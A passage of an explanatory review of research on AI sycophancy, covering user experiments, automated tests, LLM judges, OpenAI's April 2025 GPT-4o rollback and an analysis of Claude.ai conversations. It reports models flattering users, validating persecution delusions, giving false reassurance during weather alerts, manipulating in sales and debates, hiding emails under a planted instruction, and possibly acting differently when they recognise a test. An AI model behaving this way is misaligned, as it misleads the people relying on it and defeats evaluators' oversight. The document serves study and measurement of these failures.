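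The accuracy scores came from quiz questions and the ratings from discussions of policy. No user compared a right answer with a wrong one, so the results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions also varied tone along with agreement. The objective persona was told to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that users may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

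Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied tone and agreement separately. A warm, informal tone made no reliable difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but it may have affected trust. When the tone was plain, people appear to have trusted the adviser's integrity 0.61 points more if it approved than if it disapproved. When the tone was warm, the estimates imply almost no difference. The evidence that tone changed the effect of approval is weak, since the interval for that change runs from −1.14 to about zero, but a warm adviser may be able to disagree with people without losing their trust.

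### How much the null results rule out

Naveed and Fain found no reliable differences between the personas in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. These results count against the strongest version of the argument against agreeable chatbots, that every increase in agreeableness distorts people's opinions and makes their work worse. The default version was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time in one test, where 50% would be neutral. Making it more agreeable did not measurably improve its ratings or change the outcomes, so any harm may not grow in proportion to agreeableness, at least in short conversations.

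The study was too small to show that the personas had equal effects on opinion. If the groups were equal in size, each persona had about 50 people and 150 discussions. Even treating all 150 as independent, the standard error of the difference between two personas is

√(2 × 0.37 × 0.63 / 150) = 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. The study therefore had 80% power only for differences of about 16 points, and could easily have missed an increase from 37% to 50%. Because each person took part in three discussions, the true precision is probably lower.

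Counting changes of opinion also lumps opposite effects together. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes five responses to a chatbot: reversing an opinion, becoming more sure of it when the chatbot agrees, becoming less sure when the chatbot disagrees, staying the same, and moving away from the chatbot's position. If an agreeable chatbot mostly made people more sure and a critical one mostly made them less sure, both could still change the same number of ratings.

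Some of Naveed and Fain's figures fit this pattern. People moved further from the neutral midpoint in 26–28% of discussions with the three more agreeable personas, compared with 19% with the objective persona. The researchers did not test this difference statistically. They did test drops in confidence, which were more common with the objective persona than with the default, but the difference across the four personas was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056).

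So the null result on opinions does not contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who measured how sure people were of their own conduct. It also does not rule out the result of an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which Naveed and Fain cite, in which agreeable conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

The writing result is more precise. The intervals rule out a difference in final quality of more than about 0.2 points between the default and any other persona. But emails improved by only 0.3 points on average, so one persona's feedback could still be one and a half times as useful as another's. The emails were short, and the task may have been too easy for some people to need much help. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a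 technical task.

### A conversational tone and false answers

A chatbot's manner may affect whether people believe it, even when it does not agree with them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

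People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational reply weakens the "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that such a reply seems tailored because it addresses the person's exact question. Developers often combine a conversational style with warmth, which is a separate trait. Since training for warmth can make models less accurate, a chatbot's manner could become more convincing as its answers become less reliable.

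The experiment shows that a conversational style can make false answers more believable, but not that it makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The style might make true answers more believable by the same amount, which would also help people accept good advice. To test this, researchers would have to give some people correct answers in both styles.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways of encouraging people to check the answer. Some people saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may already have been suspicious, so the button may not have caused their doubt. Comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button would avoid this problem.

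### Arguing back less

Defending an opinion in conversation may help people keep it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on whether people defend themselves less against a machine than against a person. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases and always argued against the person's initial view.

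People who thought they were talking to a machine argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, so they raise fewer objections, including ones that might have protected their own view.

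Random assignment supports the claim that the label affected both how much people argued and how much they changed their views. It doesn't establish that arguing less caused the persuasion, because people who are already being persuaded also have fewer objections. A stronger test would be to ask half of the participants to write an objection in every turn and see whether this removed the label's effect.

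Other experiments found no advantage in telling people that the source was an AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, people who talked with GPT-4o for five minutes or five rounds became less certain of false or unsupported beliefs, whether they thought their partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the same reply lower and trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

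Cheng and colleagues' result may differ because of the format. People in that experiment read a single reply and could not argue, so arguing less could not make a difference. The experiment that Tech Policy Press describes did involve a conversation, but its result may differ because of the topic. Tomaino's participants discussed personal preferences, on which a chatbot has no obvious expertise, while this experiment concerned factual beliefs, where strong evidence may leave people with little to say to any partner.

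AI can often be persuaded. Under pressure from a simulated user, the default version of GPT-5.4-mini ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the version told to hold its ground. People who assume that AI can't be persuaded may therefore hold back from arguing with a chatbot that would have given way, even when the chatbot was right.

### When satisfaction, confidence, accuracy and behaviour diverge

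In the three-week study, people found conversations with the agreeable chatbot more helpful than those with the neutral one, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow its advice. A developer who surveyed them after each conversation would therefore have chosen the agreeable chatbot. But its users' emotional well-being was no better than the neutral group's, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so a measure of social behaviour alone would have shown no benefit or harm.

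Confidence followed a different pattern from satisfaction. In the same study, people with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not reliably more certain than people with the neutral one. This result and the drops in confidence that Naveed and Fain observed suggest that a challenge lowers confidence more than agreement raises it. The difference may depend on how firmly people already hold a view and how bluntly the chatbot disagrees.

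In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, contradicting people's guesses made them less confident but did not reliably help them find the rule. People who received feedback from the objective persona put more work into their emails, adding about 15 words on average compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic persona, but their final emails were no better.

Later behaviour is the hardest of these outcomes to measure. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise and whether they would use the chatbot again, but these questions measure intentions. Someone who feels justified straight after a conversation may still apologise the next morning when they see the other person. Measuring what people did would require a survey some weeks later, ideally of both people in the quarrel.

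## Automated tests without human listeners

Developers release new models every few months, and they can't recruit thousands of people to test each one. Automated tests replace the listener, the rater or both with software. There are three main kinds, and many studies combine them.

In a fixed-prompt test, researchers send the same questions to every model, which makes the comparison fair, and score the replies against criteria written in advance. Adding another model takes little extra work. But the scores don't measure what a reader would come to believe, and most such tests stop after one reply.

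In a simulated-user test, a second language model plays the person being persuaded. Researchers can run long conversations this way at little expense, including ones that would be unethical with real people, such as attempts to radicalise someone. The test can't show how much people would change their views unless researchers have checked that the simulator reacts as people do.

An LLM judge can label far more replies than people could read. Its labels, like a fixed-prompt score, don't show whether a reply affected anyone, and researchers have to check them against human labels.

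### Scoring advice on online security

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about online privacy and security, adapted from Reddit posts. For each question, experts listed facts a reply should include and mistakes it should avoid, each worth one to five points. The score is the share of the available points a reply earns.

One question concerns Tor, software that hides what people do online, and its "bridges", which hide that they are using Tor. A reply earns 13 points for including three facts and 8 for avoiding two mistakes. A reply that said nothing about bridges would earn 8 of the 21 points, or 38%, just for making neither mistake. A reply that included all three facts but made the serious error of claiming that bridges do not hide the use of Tor would still earn 16 points, a fairly high score of 76%.

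The models averaged 82%, and 14% of replies scored below 65%. Some of the weak replies gave false reassurance. When a user asked about moving a file into an encrypted vault, models correctly praised the vault but did not warn that the original copy would still be on the computer. In reply to a question about stalking, models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the criteria as an LLM judge. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on facts, but only 0.78 on delivery, which includes tone and clarity. Meiklejohn and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions until agreement stopped improving, so its scores may match the experts' less closely on new questions.

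### Calm answers during a weather warning

Severe weather is useful for testing false reassurance because official records show whether a warning was active. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) began with an incident in Tucson, Arizona. During a flash flood warning, a version of a weather assistant that had no access to official alerts told the user there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

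To find out how often this happens, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts and the weather at the time over four days in October 2026, then replayed them to five versions of the assistant. The test included 69 cases with an active alert, 32 without one and 16 outside the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote every reply.

| Version | Sees alerts | False reassurance during an alert | Alarm with no alert |
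|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as shipped | Yes | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% |
| Neutral prompt | Yes | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% |
| Neutral prompt | No | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% |
| Neutral prompt, told to disclose that it can't see alerts | No | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% |
| Bare question, no other instructions | No | 0% (0 of 69) | – |

In the last row, Claude responded to the bare question by asking what the user was preparing for. It gave no guidance that could be right or wrong, so the zero is not a success. The released version has 66 cases because three requests failed.

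All 57 falsely reassuring replies in the replay described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. No reply in the replay repeated the Tucson error of denying that an alert existed.

Because every version faced the same cases, Fadurudeen could compare two versions using only the cases in which one gave false reassurance and the other did not. If there are b such cases in one direction and c in the other, McNemar's test calculates

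(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the neutral prompt, taking the alerts away led to false reassurance in 26 cases and prevented it in none, which gives 24.0. Adding the instruction to disclose led to it in 14 cases and prevented it in 9, which gives 0.70. The instruction therefore brought no detectable benefit, though the test was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

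Claude followed that instruction in only 12 of the 69 replies. Fadurudeen contrasts this result with a test by Zhu and colleagues, in which a similar instruction reduced AI agents' false reports of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. Those agents were reporting on tools that had failed, whereas Claude could not tell from the weather data that an alert was missing. Replies that both disclosed the gap and reassured the user were counted as disclosure, so the true rate of false reassurance may be higher than 44.9%.

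### The opposite error

An assistant could avoid false reassurance by raising an alarm every day, but users would soon learn to ignore it. With the neutral prompt, even the version that could see alerts raised an alarm in 28 of the 32 cases that had no alert, though it rated the danger as only "minor" in 27 of them. If only ratings of "moderate" or worse count as alarms, its false alarm rate falls from 87.5% to 3.1%. By the same measure, the rate was 46.9% for the two neutral versions that couldn't see alerts.

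The shipped prompt included a sentence instructing Claude to state plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding this sentence to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the shipped prompt raised them only from 0% to 3.1%, so something else in that prompt must also prevent false alarms.

The false reassurance rate depends on the reply's wording, while the false alarm rate depends on a separate severity rating in the reply. A reply that sounded calm but carried a "minor" rating could count as false reassurance during an alert and as a false alarm on a quiet day. This may be one reason the versions without alerts did so badly on both.

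### What a text search missed

Fadurudeen first tried to find false reassurance with a text search, which looks for set patterns of words. It flagged 21 of the 342 replies to the alert cases. Labelling by hand later found 57 cases of false reassurance, only 4 of which the search had flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the search finds:

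precision = 4 / 21 = 19%

recall = 4 / 57 = 7%

Overall accuracy alone would not have shown the problem. The search classified 272 of the 342 replies correctly, or 80%, but a search that never flagged anything would have got 285 right, or 83%.

The search also gave the wrong result for disclosure, and a developer who relied on it would have adopted a remedy that did not work. The rate of false reassurance it flagged fell from 21.7% to 5.8% with the instruction, but the hand labels show no improvement. Presumably the instruction changed Claude's wording more than its message.

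The hand labels also have weaknesses, because Fadurudeen built the assistant, was the only rater, and wrote the final categories after a first round of labelling. In that round, 6 of the 66 replies from the shipped version (9.1%) counted as false reassurance. Under the final categories none did, because these replies named the hazard, even if some then played it down.

If replies that played down the alert were also counted as failures, the shipped version would have 3 failures in 66 replies, and the neutral prompt without alerts would have 33 in 69, or 34 in 69 with the instruction to disclose. The shipped version would lose its perfect score, but the benefit of seeing alerts would remain. The study is a pilot that covered one model and one assistant in one season. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days and probably missed many short-lived warnings, and the cases include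 almost no tornado or hurricane alerts.

### When a language model plays the listener

Replayed alerts can show whether a reply is false, but not how a listener would react over several turns. To simulate those reactions, most researchers give a language model a starting opinion and prompt it to answer as a person would. Moore and colleagues, who had recorded people's beliefs after every message from GPT-5, tested how closely such simulated listeners resemble people.

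They also built a version that stores beliefs as probabilities in a small network outside the language model. For the claim that social media make people stupid, the network might include the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into arguments. A fixed rule then raises or lowers the probabilities according to each argument's direction, relevance and style, and the language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. In a third version, the prompt describes the network, but the language model updates its beliefs without the fixed rule.

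| Measure | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the network | Bayesian network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0–100 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Error in reproducing people's beliefs, in points | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim, in points | 15.4 | 23.6 | 7.7 | – |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim, in points | +7.6 | +9.8 | −6.9 | – |

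The Bayesian simulator scored better on human-likeness, but the scores come from an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind. The study did not test whether people could tell the simulator from a human. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 wrote the simulator's replies, so the judge may have favoured a style similar to its own.

The second row compares simulated beliefs with those of real people who had similar starting beliefs. The simulators performed almost equally here, and all had slightly smaller errors than using another real person's belief as the prediction (15.1 points). That baseline is easy to beat. If people's final beliefs follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error only 71% (1/√2) as large as guessing with a randomly chosen person's belief. The comparison covered only one claim, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot result.

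The stronger evidence against plain prompting comes from a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. It moved the plainly prompted simulator further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved the simulator's belief by less than one point, while repetition moved it from 3 to 92. The researchers did not try this persuader on people, but few people would change their minds so completely because someone repeated a sentence four times.

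The choice of simulator also changed how persuaders ranked. Ranked against five 2026 models, the repeating persuader came second with the plain simulator and last with the Bayesian one. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for persuading the plain simulator might therefore teach it to repeat itself.

Simulators also seem too agreeable in other kinds of conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who were using AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback, so the agents appeared more successful than they were with people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. When real customers lost interest, their simulated counterparts failed to reproduce the decline. Lowering every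 simulated customer's enthusiasm by the same amount would not fix this.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users can be confounded even when treatments are randomly assigned, because changing the treatment in the prompt may also change the kind of person the model simulates. For example, a model playing a customer may act more gullible when the prompt includes a pushy salesman. The result would then mix the effect of the sales pitch with the effect of simulating a different customer.

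### Attempts to persuade on harmful topics

These problems matter less when researchers want to know only whether a model will try to persuade. The simulated user has to keep the conversation going, but its opinions don't have to shift the way a real person's would. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. One model is instructed to persuade, another plays the listener, and an LLM judge labels whether each message tries to persuade. The topics range from controversial issues and conspiracy theories to incitement and radicalisation.

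In June 2025, many open and commercial models were often willing to try to persuade people on harmful topics, and jailbreaking could make them more willing. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the results don't show how often current models would comply. The choice of simulated listener may also affect how many attempts are counted, as the Google DeepMind study of manipulation suggested.

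### Flattery that passes a safety check

A test of whether a model refused a harmful request can miss other ways the model pleases the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 replies to 350 prompts from eight versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 for *The Granularity Gap*. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and separately for refusal. Of the replies, 18.8% passed the refusal check but scored 3 or more for sycophancy.

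In one case, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and demanded that the model call it a breakthrough. The model agreed, called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci. The judge gave this reply the maximum score for sycophancy but passed it, because inventing a colour is harmless and so there was nothing to refuse.

Keough acknowledges that refusal and sycophancy are largely different things, so the check did not malfunction. The result shows why a refusal rate should not be used as evidence that a model is honest with its users. The 18.8% figure does not estimate how often people receive such replies, because the prompts were designed to provoke sycophancy and another language model wrote most of them. The figure also includes replies written under instructions to resist. A short instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average sycophancy score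 on demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Keough checked the judge's verdicts on 73 replies against human ratings. People thought that 9 of the replies should fail. The judge caught 6 of these and failed no others, so it agreed with people on 70 of 73, or 95.9%. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 64, or 87.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

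κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is (9/73 × 6/73) + (64/73 × 67/73), or 0.815. Kappa is therefore (0.959 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.78. The interval is wide, from 0.42 to 1.00, because there were so few failures.

The judge and the human raters agreed on pass-or-fail verdicts with a kappa of 0.78, which usually counts as good. Their scores for how severe the sycophancy was had a correlation of only 0.23. The human ratings were also a weak standard, because the five raters included Keough and three family members, and they agreed poorly with one another about severity.

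Other 2026 studies found that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, or better.

- In *FIGS* (2026), a test designed to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, two judges reached a weighted kappa of 0.75 and 0.82 with the human labels, compared with 0.60 between people. On a fresh set of replies, the judges' agreement fell to between 0.63 and 0.68.
- In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the judge had a kappa of 0.70 with the majority of four annotators, who had an average of 0.63 with each other. A majority is steadier than any single annotator, so the comparison favours the judge.
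- In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the judge and a person agreed on 79.0% of labels, and two people agreed on 72.9%.

A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes. If each rater is right 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two raters will agree about 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. A judge that is right 93% of the time will agree with one rater about 0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16 = 79% of the time. But agreement could also be high because the judge and the raters make the same mistakes, for example if a gentle tone makes both overlook a missing warning.

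Judges can share mistakes. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors, two judges disagreed about 530 replies. The researchers decided that 520 of these were sycophantic, so the more lenient judge was nearly always wrong when the two disagreed. In a random sample of 100 replies on which the judges agreed, the researchers found another 10 sycophantic replies that both had passed. The hard cases mixed reassurance, hedging, partial agreement and correction. Keough found a similar pattern with four judges, whose scores differed by an average of 1.66 points for moderately sycophantic replies and 0.14 for clean ones.

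A judge's mistakes distort a comparison less when they are the same in every group. The judge in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* sometimes marked correct replies as wrong, but at a similar rate in each group, so subtracting one group's result from another's removes most of the error. In the weather study, the text search's errors differed between versions, so the results showed a benefit that did not exist.

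Precision and recall matter more than agreement for finding individual bad replies. The sycophancy judge in *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories of a user, had 83% precision and 81% recall on 50 replies. The text search had only 19% and 7%, but its task was different, so the comparison doesn't show that a judge would have caught calm answers during a storm.

### Sycophancy that one reply cannot show

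Even a good judge sometimes can't tell from the reply alone whether a model is being sycophantic. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad. They repeated each question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its verdict.

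The share of replies that switched ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. These figures may overstate sycophancy. A model that gave its usual verdict 80% of the time would depart from it in 20% of replies even if the user's preference had no effect. A preference can also be relevant, since a hobby may be a good choice for someone who enjoys it. Models switched more often on relationships and work than on health or the environment, which would fit this explanation.

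Jiang and colleagues then tested whether software could recognise a switch from the reply alone. They measured the chance that a detector would give a randomly chosen switched reply a higher score than an unswitched one, where guessing gives 50%. Two small LLM judges reached 59% and 54%. The best detector trained on examples averaged 70%, but detectors did worse on replies from models that were not in their training data.

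Larger judges might do better, and the researchers made the task harder by forbidding the models to mention the user's preference. But a reply that calls a choice good reads much the same whether or not the model would have told a user with a different preference that it was bad. To find this kind of sycophancy, a tester has to vary the user's preference and compare the replies.

### Rankings that change with the task

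A developer or regulator might hope to rank models by how manipulative they are. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 simulated scenarios: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They first used five tasks, which were bargaining, debating, sharing a common fund, selling a product and choosing a candidate on a committee. For each pair of tasks, they compared the models' rankings with Spearman's correlation. With six models, this is

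ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. The average over the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, close to no relationship. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, the correlation between any one pair of tasks is weak evidence. If the rankings were unrelated, a single correlation would typically differ from zero by about 1/√5 = 0.45, and the average of ten correlations by about 0.14. So the result counts against a strong general tendency to manipulate, but it could have missed a weak one.

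The tasks also measured different things. The sales score was the share of false or misleading answers to a buyer's questions, which measures propensity. In the debates, each model had to argue for a false claim, and the score depended on whether simulated jurors moved towards it, which is closer to efficacy. The committee score was how far a model's private ratings favoured its own candidate before any discussion, when the model had not yet influenced anyone. These differences in measurement, rather than differences between the models, may explain some of the disagreement between rankings.

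Zaman and colleagues also varied whether the prompt forbade or allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard it was to succeed honestly. Difficulty mattered most in debates, sales and the committee, the incentive mattered most in bargaining, and the prompt mattered most for the common fund. In sales, difficulty depended on whether the product had defects to hide, so a safety test that varied only the prompt would miss the main influence on a sales chatbot.

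The researchers registered predictions for a sixth task before running it. A hidden instruction discouraged an email-sorting assistant from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. As predicted, the prompt's instructions about manipulation mattered most. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost none of these messages, even when the prompt allowed manipulation. Llama 3.3 70B mishandled them 72 percentage points more often than other messages when the prompt allowed manipulation, and 20 points more often when the prompt forbade it.

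Nobody told the models they were being tested, but the researchers did not measure whether the models recognised the test. A model that recognises an artificial scenario may behave differently with a real inbox or customer.

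## Products in use, and what developers report

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published a short account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April 2025. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which gave more detail about training and testing.

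### What OpenAI changed

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply a lead of 0.3 over a flattering one, while users' clicks give the flattering reply a lead of 0.5. If the clicks make up a share w of the total reward, the candid reply's overall lead is

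0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w

This is 0.22 when w is 10% and −0.10 when w is 50%. If the model starts with an even split and the drift penalty has weight β = 0.1, training would lead it to reply candidly 90% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. The main reward favours candour equally in both cases, but in the second the clicks outweigh it.

### The tests it passed

The results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm from malicious users, but a model can also flatter users who mean no harm. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it.

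The company also ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new training had rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up clicks. Approval could therefore have risen even if the replies had become more flattering without becoming better.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the update because the test results were good and users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

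By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, which it says reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to let some volunteers try models early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI announced these changes within days of the withdrawal, too early to know whether they would work.

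### What OpenAI knew and what it supposed

OpenAI could establish some facts from its own records, including the dates, the new reward signal, the missing sycophancy test and the testers' doubts. The cause is less certain. OpenAI said without qualification in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have" contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

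Neither account gives the rate of sycophancy before and after the update. Neither describes OpenAI retraining the model without the user ratings, which could have separated their effect from that of the other changes. The episode is consistent with the evidence that training can amplify a mild tendency to agree, but it does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### How users notice flattery

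Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people recognise sycophancy outside the laboratory. They searched r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments. These were written by 54,014 people from July to December 2025.

Some users noticed stock praise, such as replies that called every question excellent. Others proposed business ideas they knew to be bad, and ChatGPT approved of them all. Users also compared its replies with those of other chatbots, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed. This last method resembles the test by Jiang and colleagues, and can reveal agreement that a single reply would not show.

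Many people tried to prevent the flattery with custom instructions, which came up in about 8% of the discussions. One user recommended asking neutral questions. This user warned that ChatGPT will steer you towards an allergy if you write that you feel ill after eating bananas and have read about allergies, and suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. The neutral question may get a more balanced reply, but it leaves out the symptoms, which any good adviser would need to know. Other users skipped over the compliments, switched to a different chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

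People dealing with trauma, loneliness or low self-esteem described sycophancy as a source of support, and some credited it with saving their lives. One user, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek help. Such a statement can be true, and the same reply can still contain unwelcome advice, so it is not necessarily sycophancy. Some of the people who defended sycophancy may therefore have been defending warmth. Another user, who had health anxiety, found that ChatGPT gave statistics about illness whenever asked, which made the anxiety worse.

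Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, and suggest that it could have therapeutic uses under professional supervision. But the posts show only that some people felt better, not that they were better off than they would have been with an equally kind but more honest chatbot.

The study's estimates of positive sentiment (9.96% of discussions) and negative sentiment (9.46%) are rough because they come from counting words associated with emotions, which can easily misclassify sarcasm as praise. The sample also leaves out people who never noticed the flattery. There may be many of them, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not seem to notice the chatbot's bias.

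### Conversations that may weaken judgement

Conversation records include people who noticed nothing wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic collaborators, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", in which people come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. They rated validating a questionable belief as moderate potential for distorting a person's view of reality, and confirming a delusion as severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message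 Claude had drafted.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
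| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Severely vulnerable user, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, health and wellness | About 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% |

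Severe cases are rare, but at the first rate in the table, a service would still have 76,000 of them among 100 million daily conversations. This estimate assumes that the service's model and users resemble Claude and its users, and Sharma and colleagues do not expect this to be true of other companies' products.

Potential distortions of reality came mostly from Claude validating what users said, and seldom from invented facts. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. Chandra and colleagues had predicted a similar spiral from simulations. In other conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for people to send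 word for word. Some people later regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

The accuracy of these rates depends on how well Claude Opus 4.5 judged the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that a small error rate could distort the results. If the judge wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% reported.

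Other errors would make the rates too low. The first filter dropped about 10% of the conversations it should have kept, and someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

### Why user ratings cannot show cause

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many had expressed regret.

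This pattern could arise even if nobody prefers harmful replies. Suppose people who discuss their feelings click thumbs-up 90% of the time and everyone else 70% of the time, regardless of the reply. If the first group accounts for 80% of the conversations with potential for harm, and 20% of the others, the approval rates will be

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

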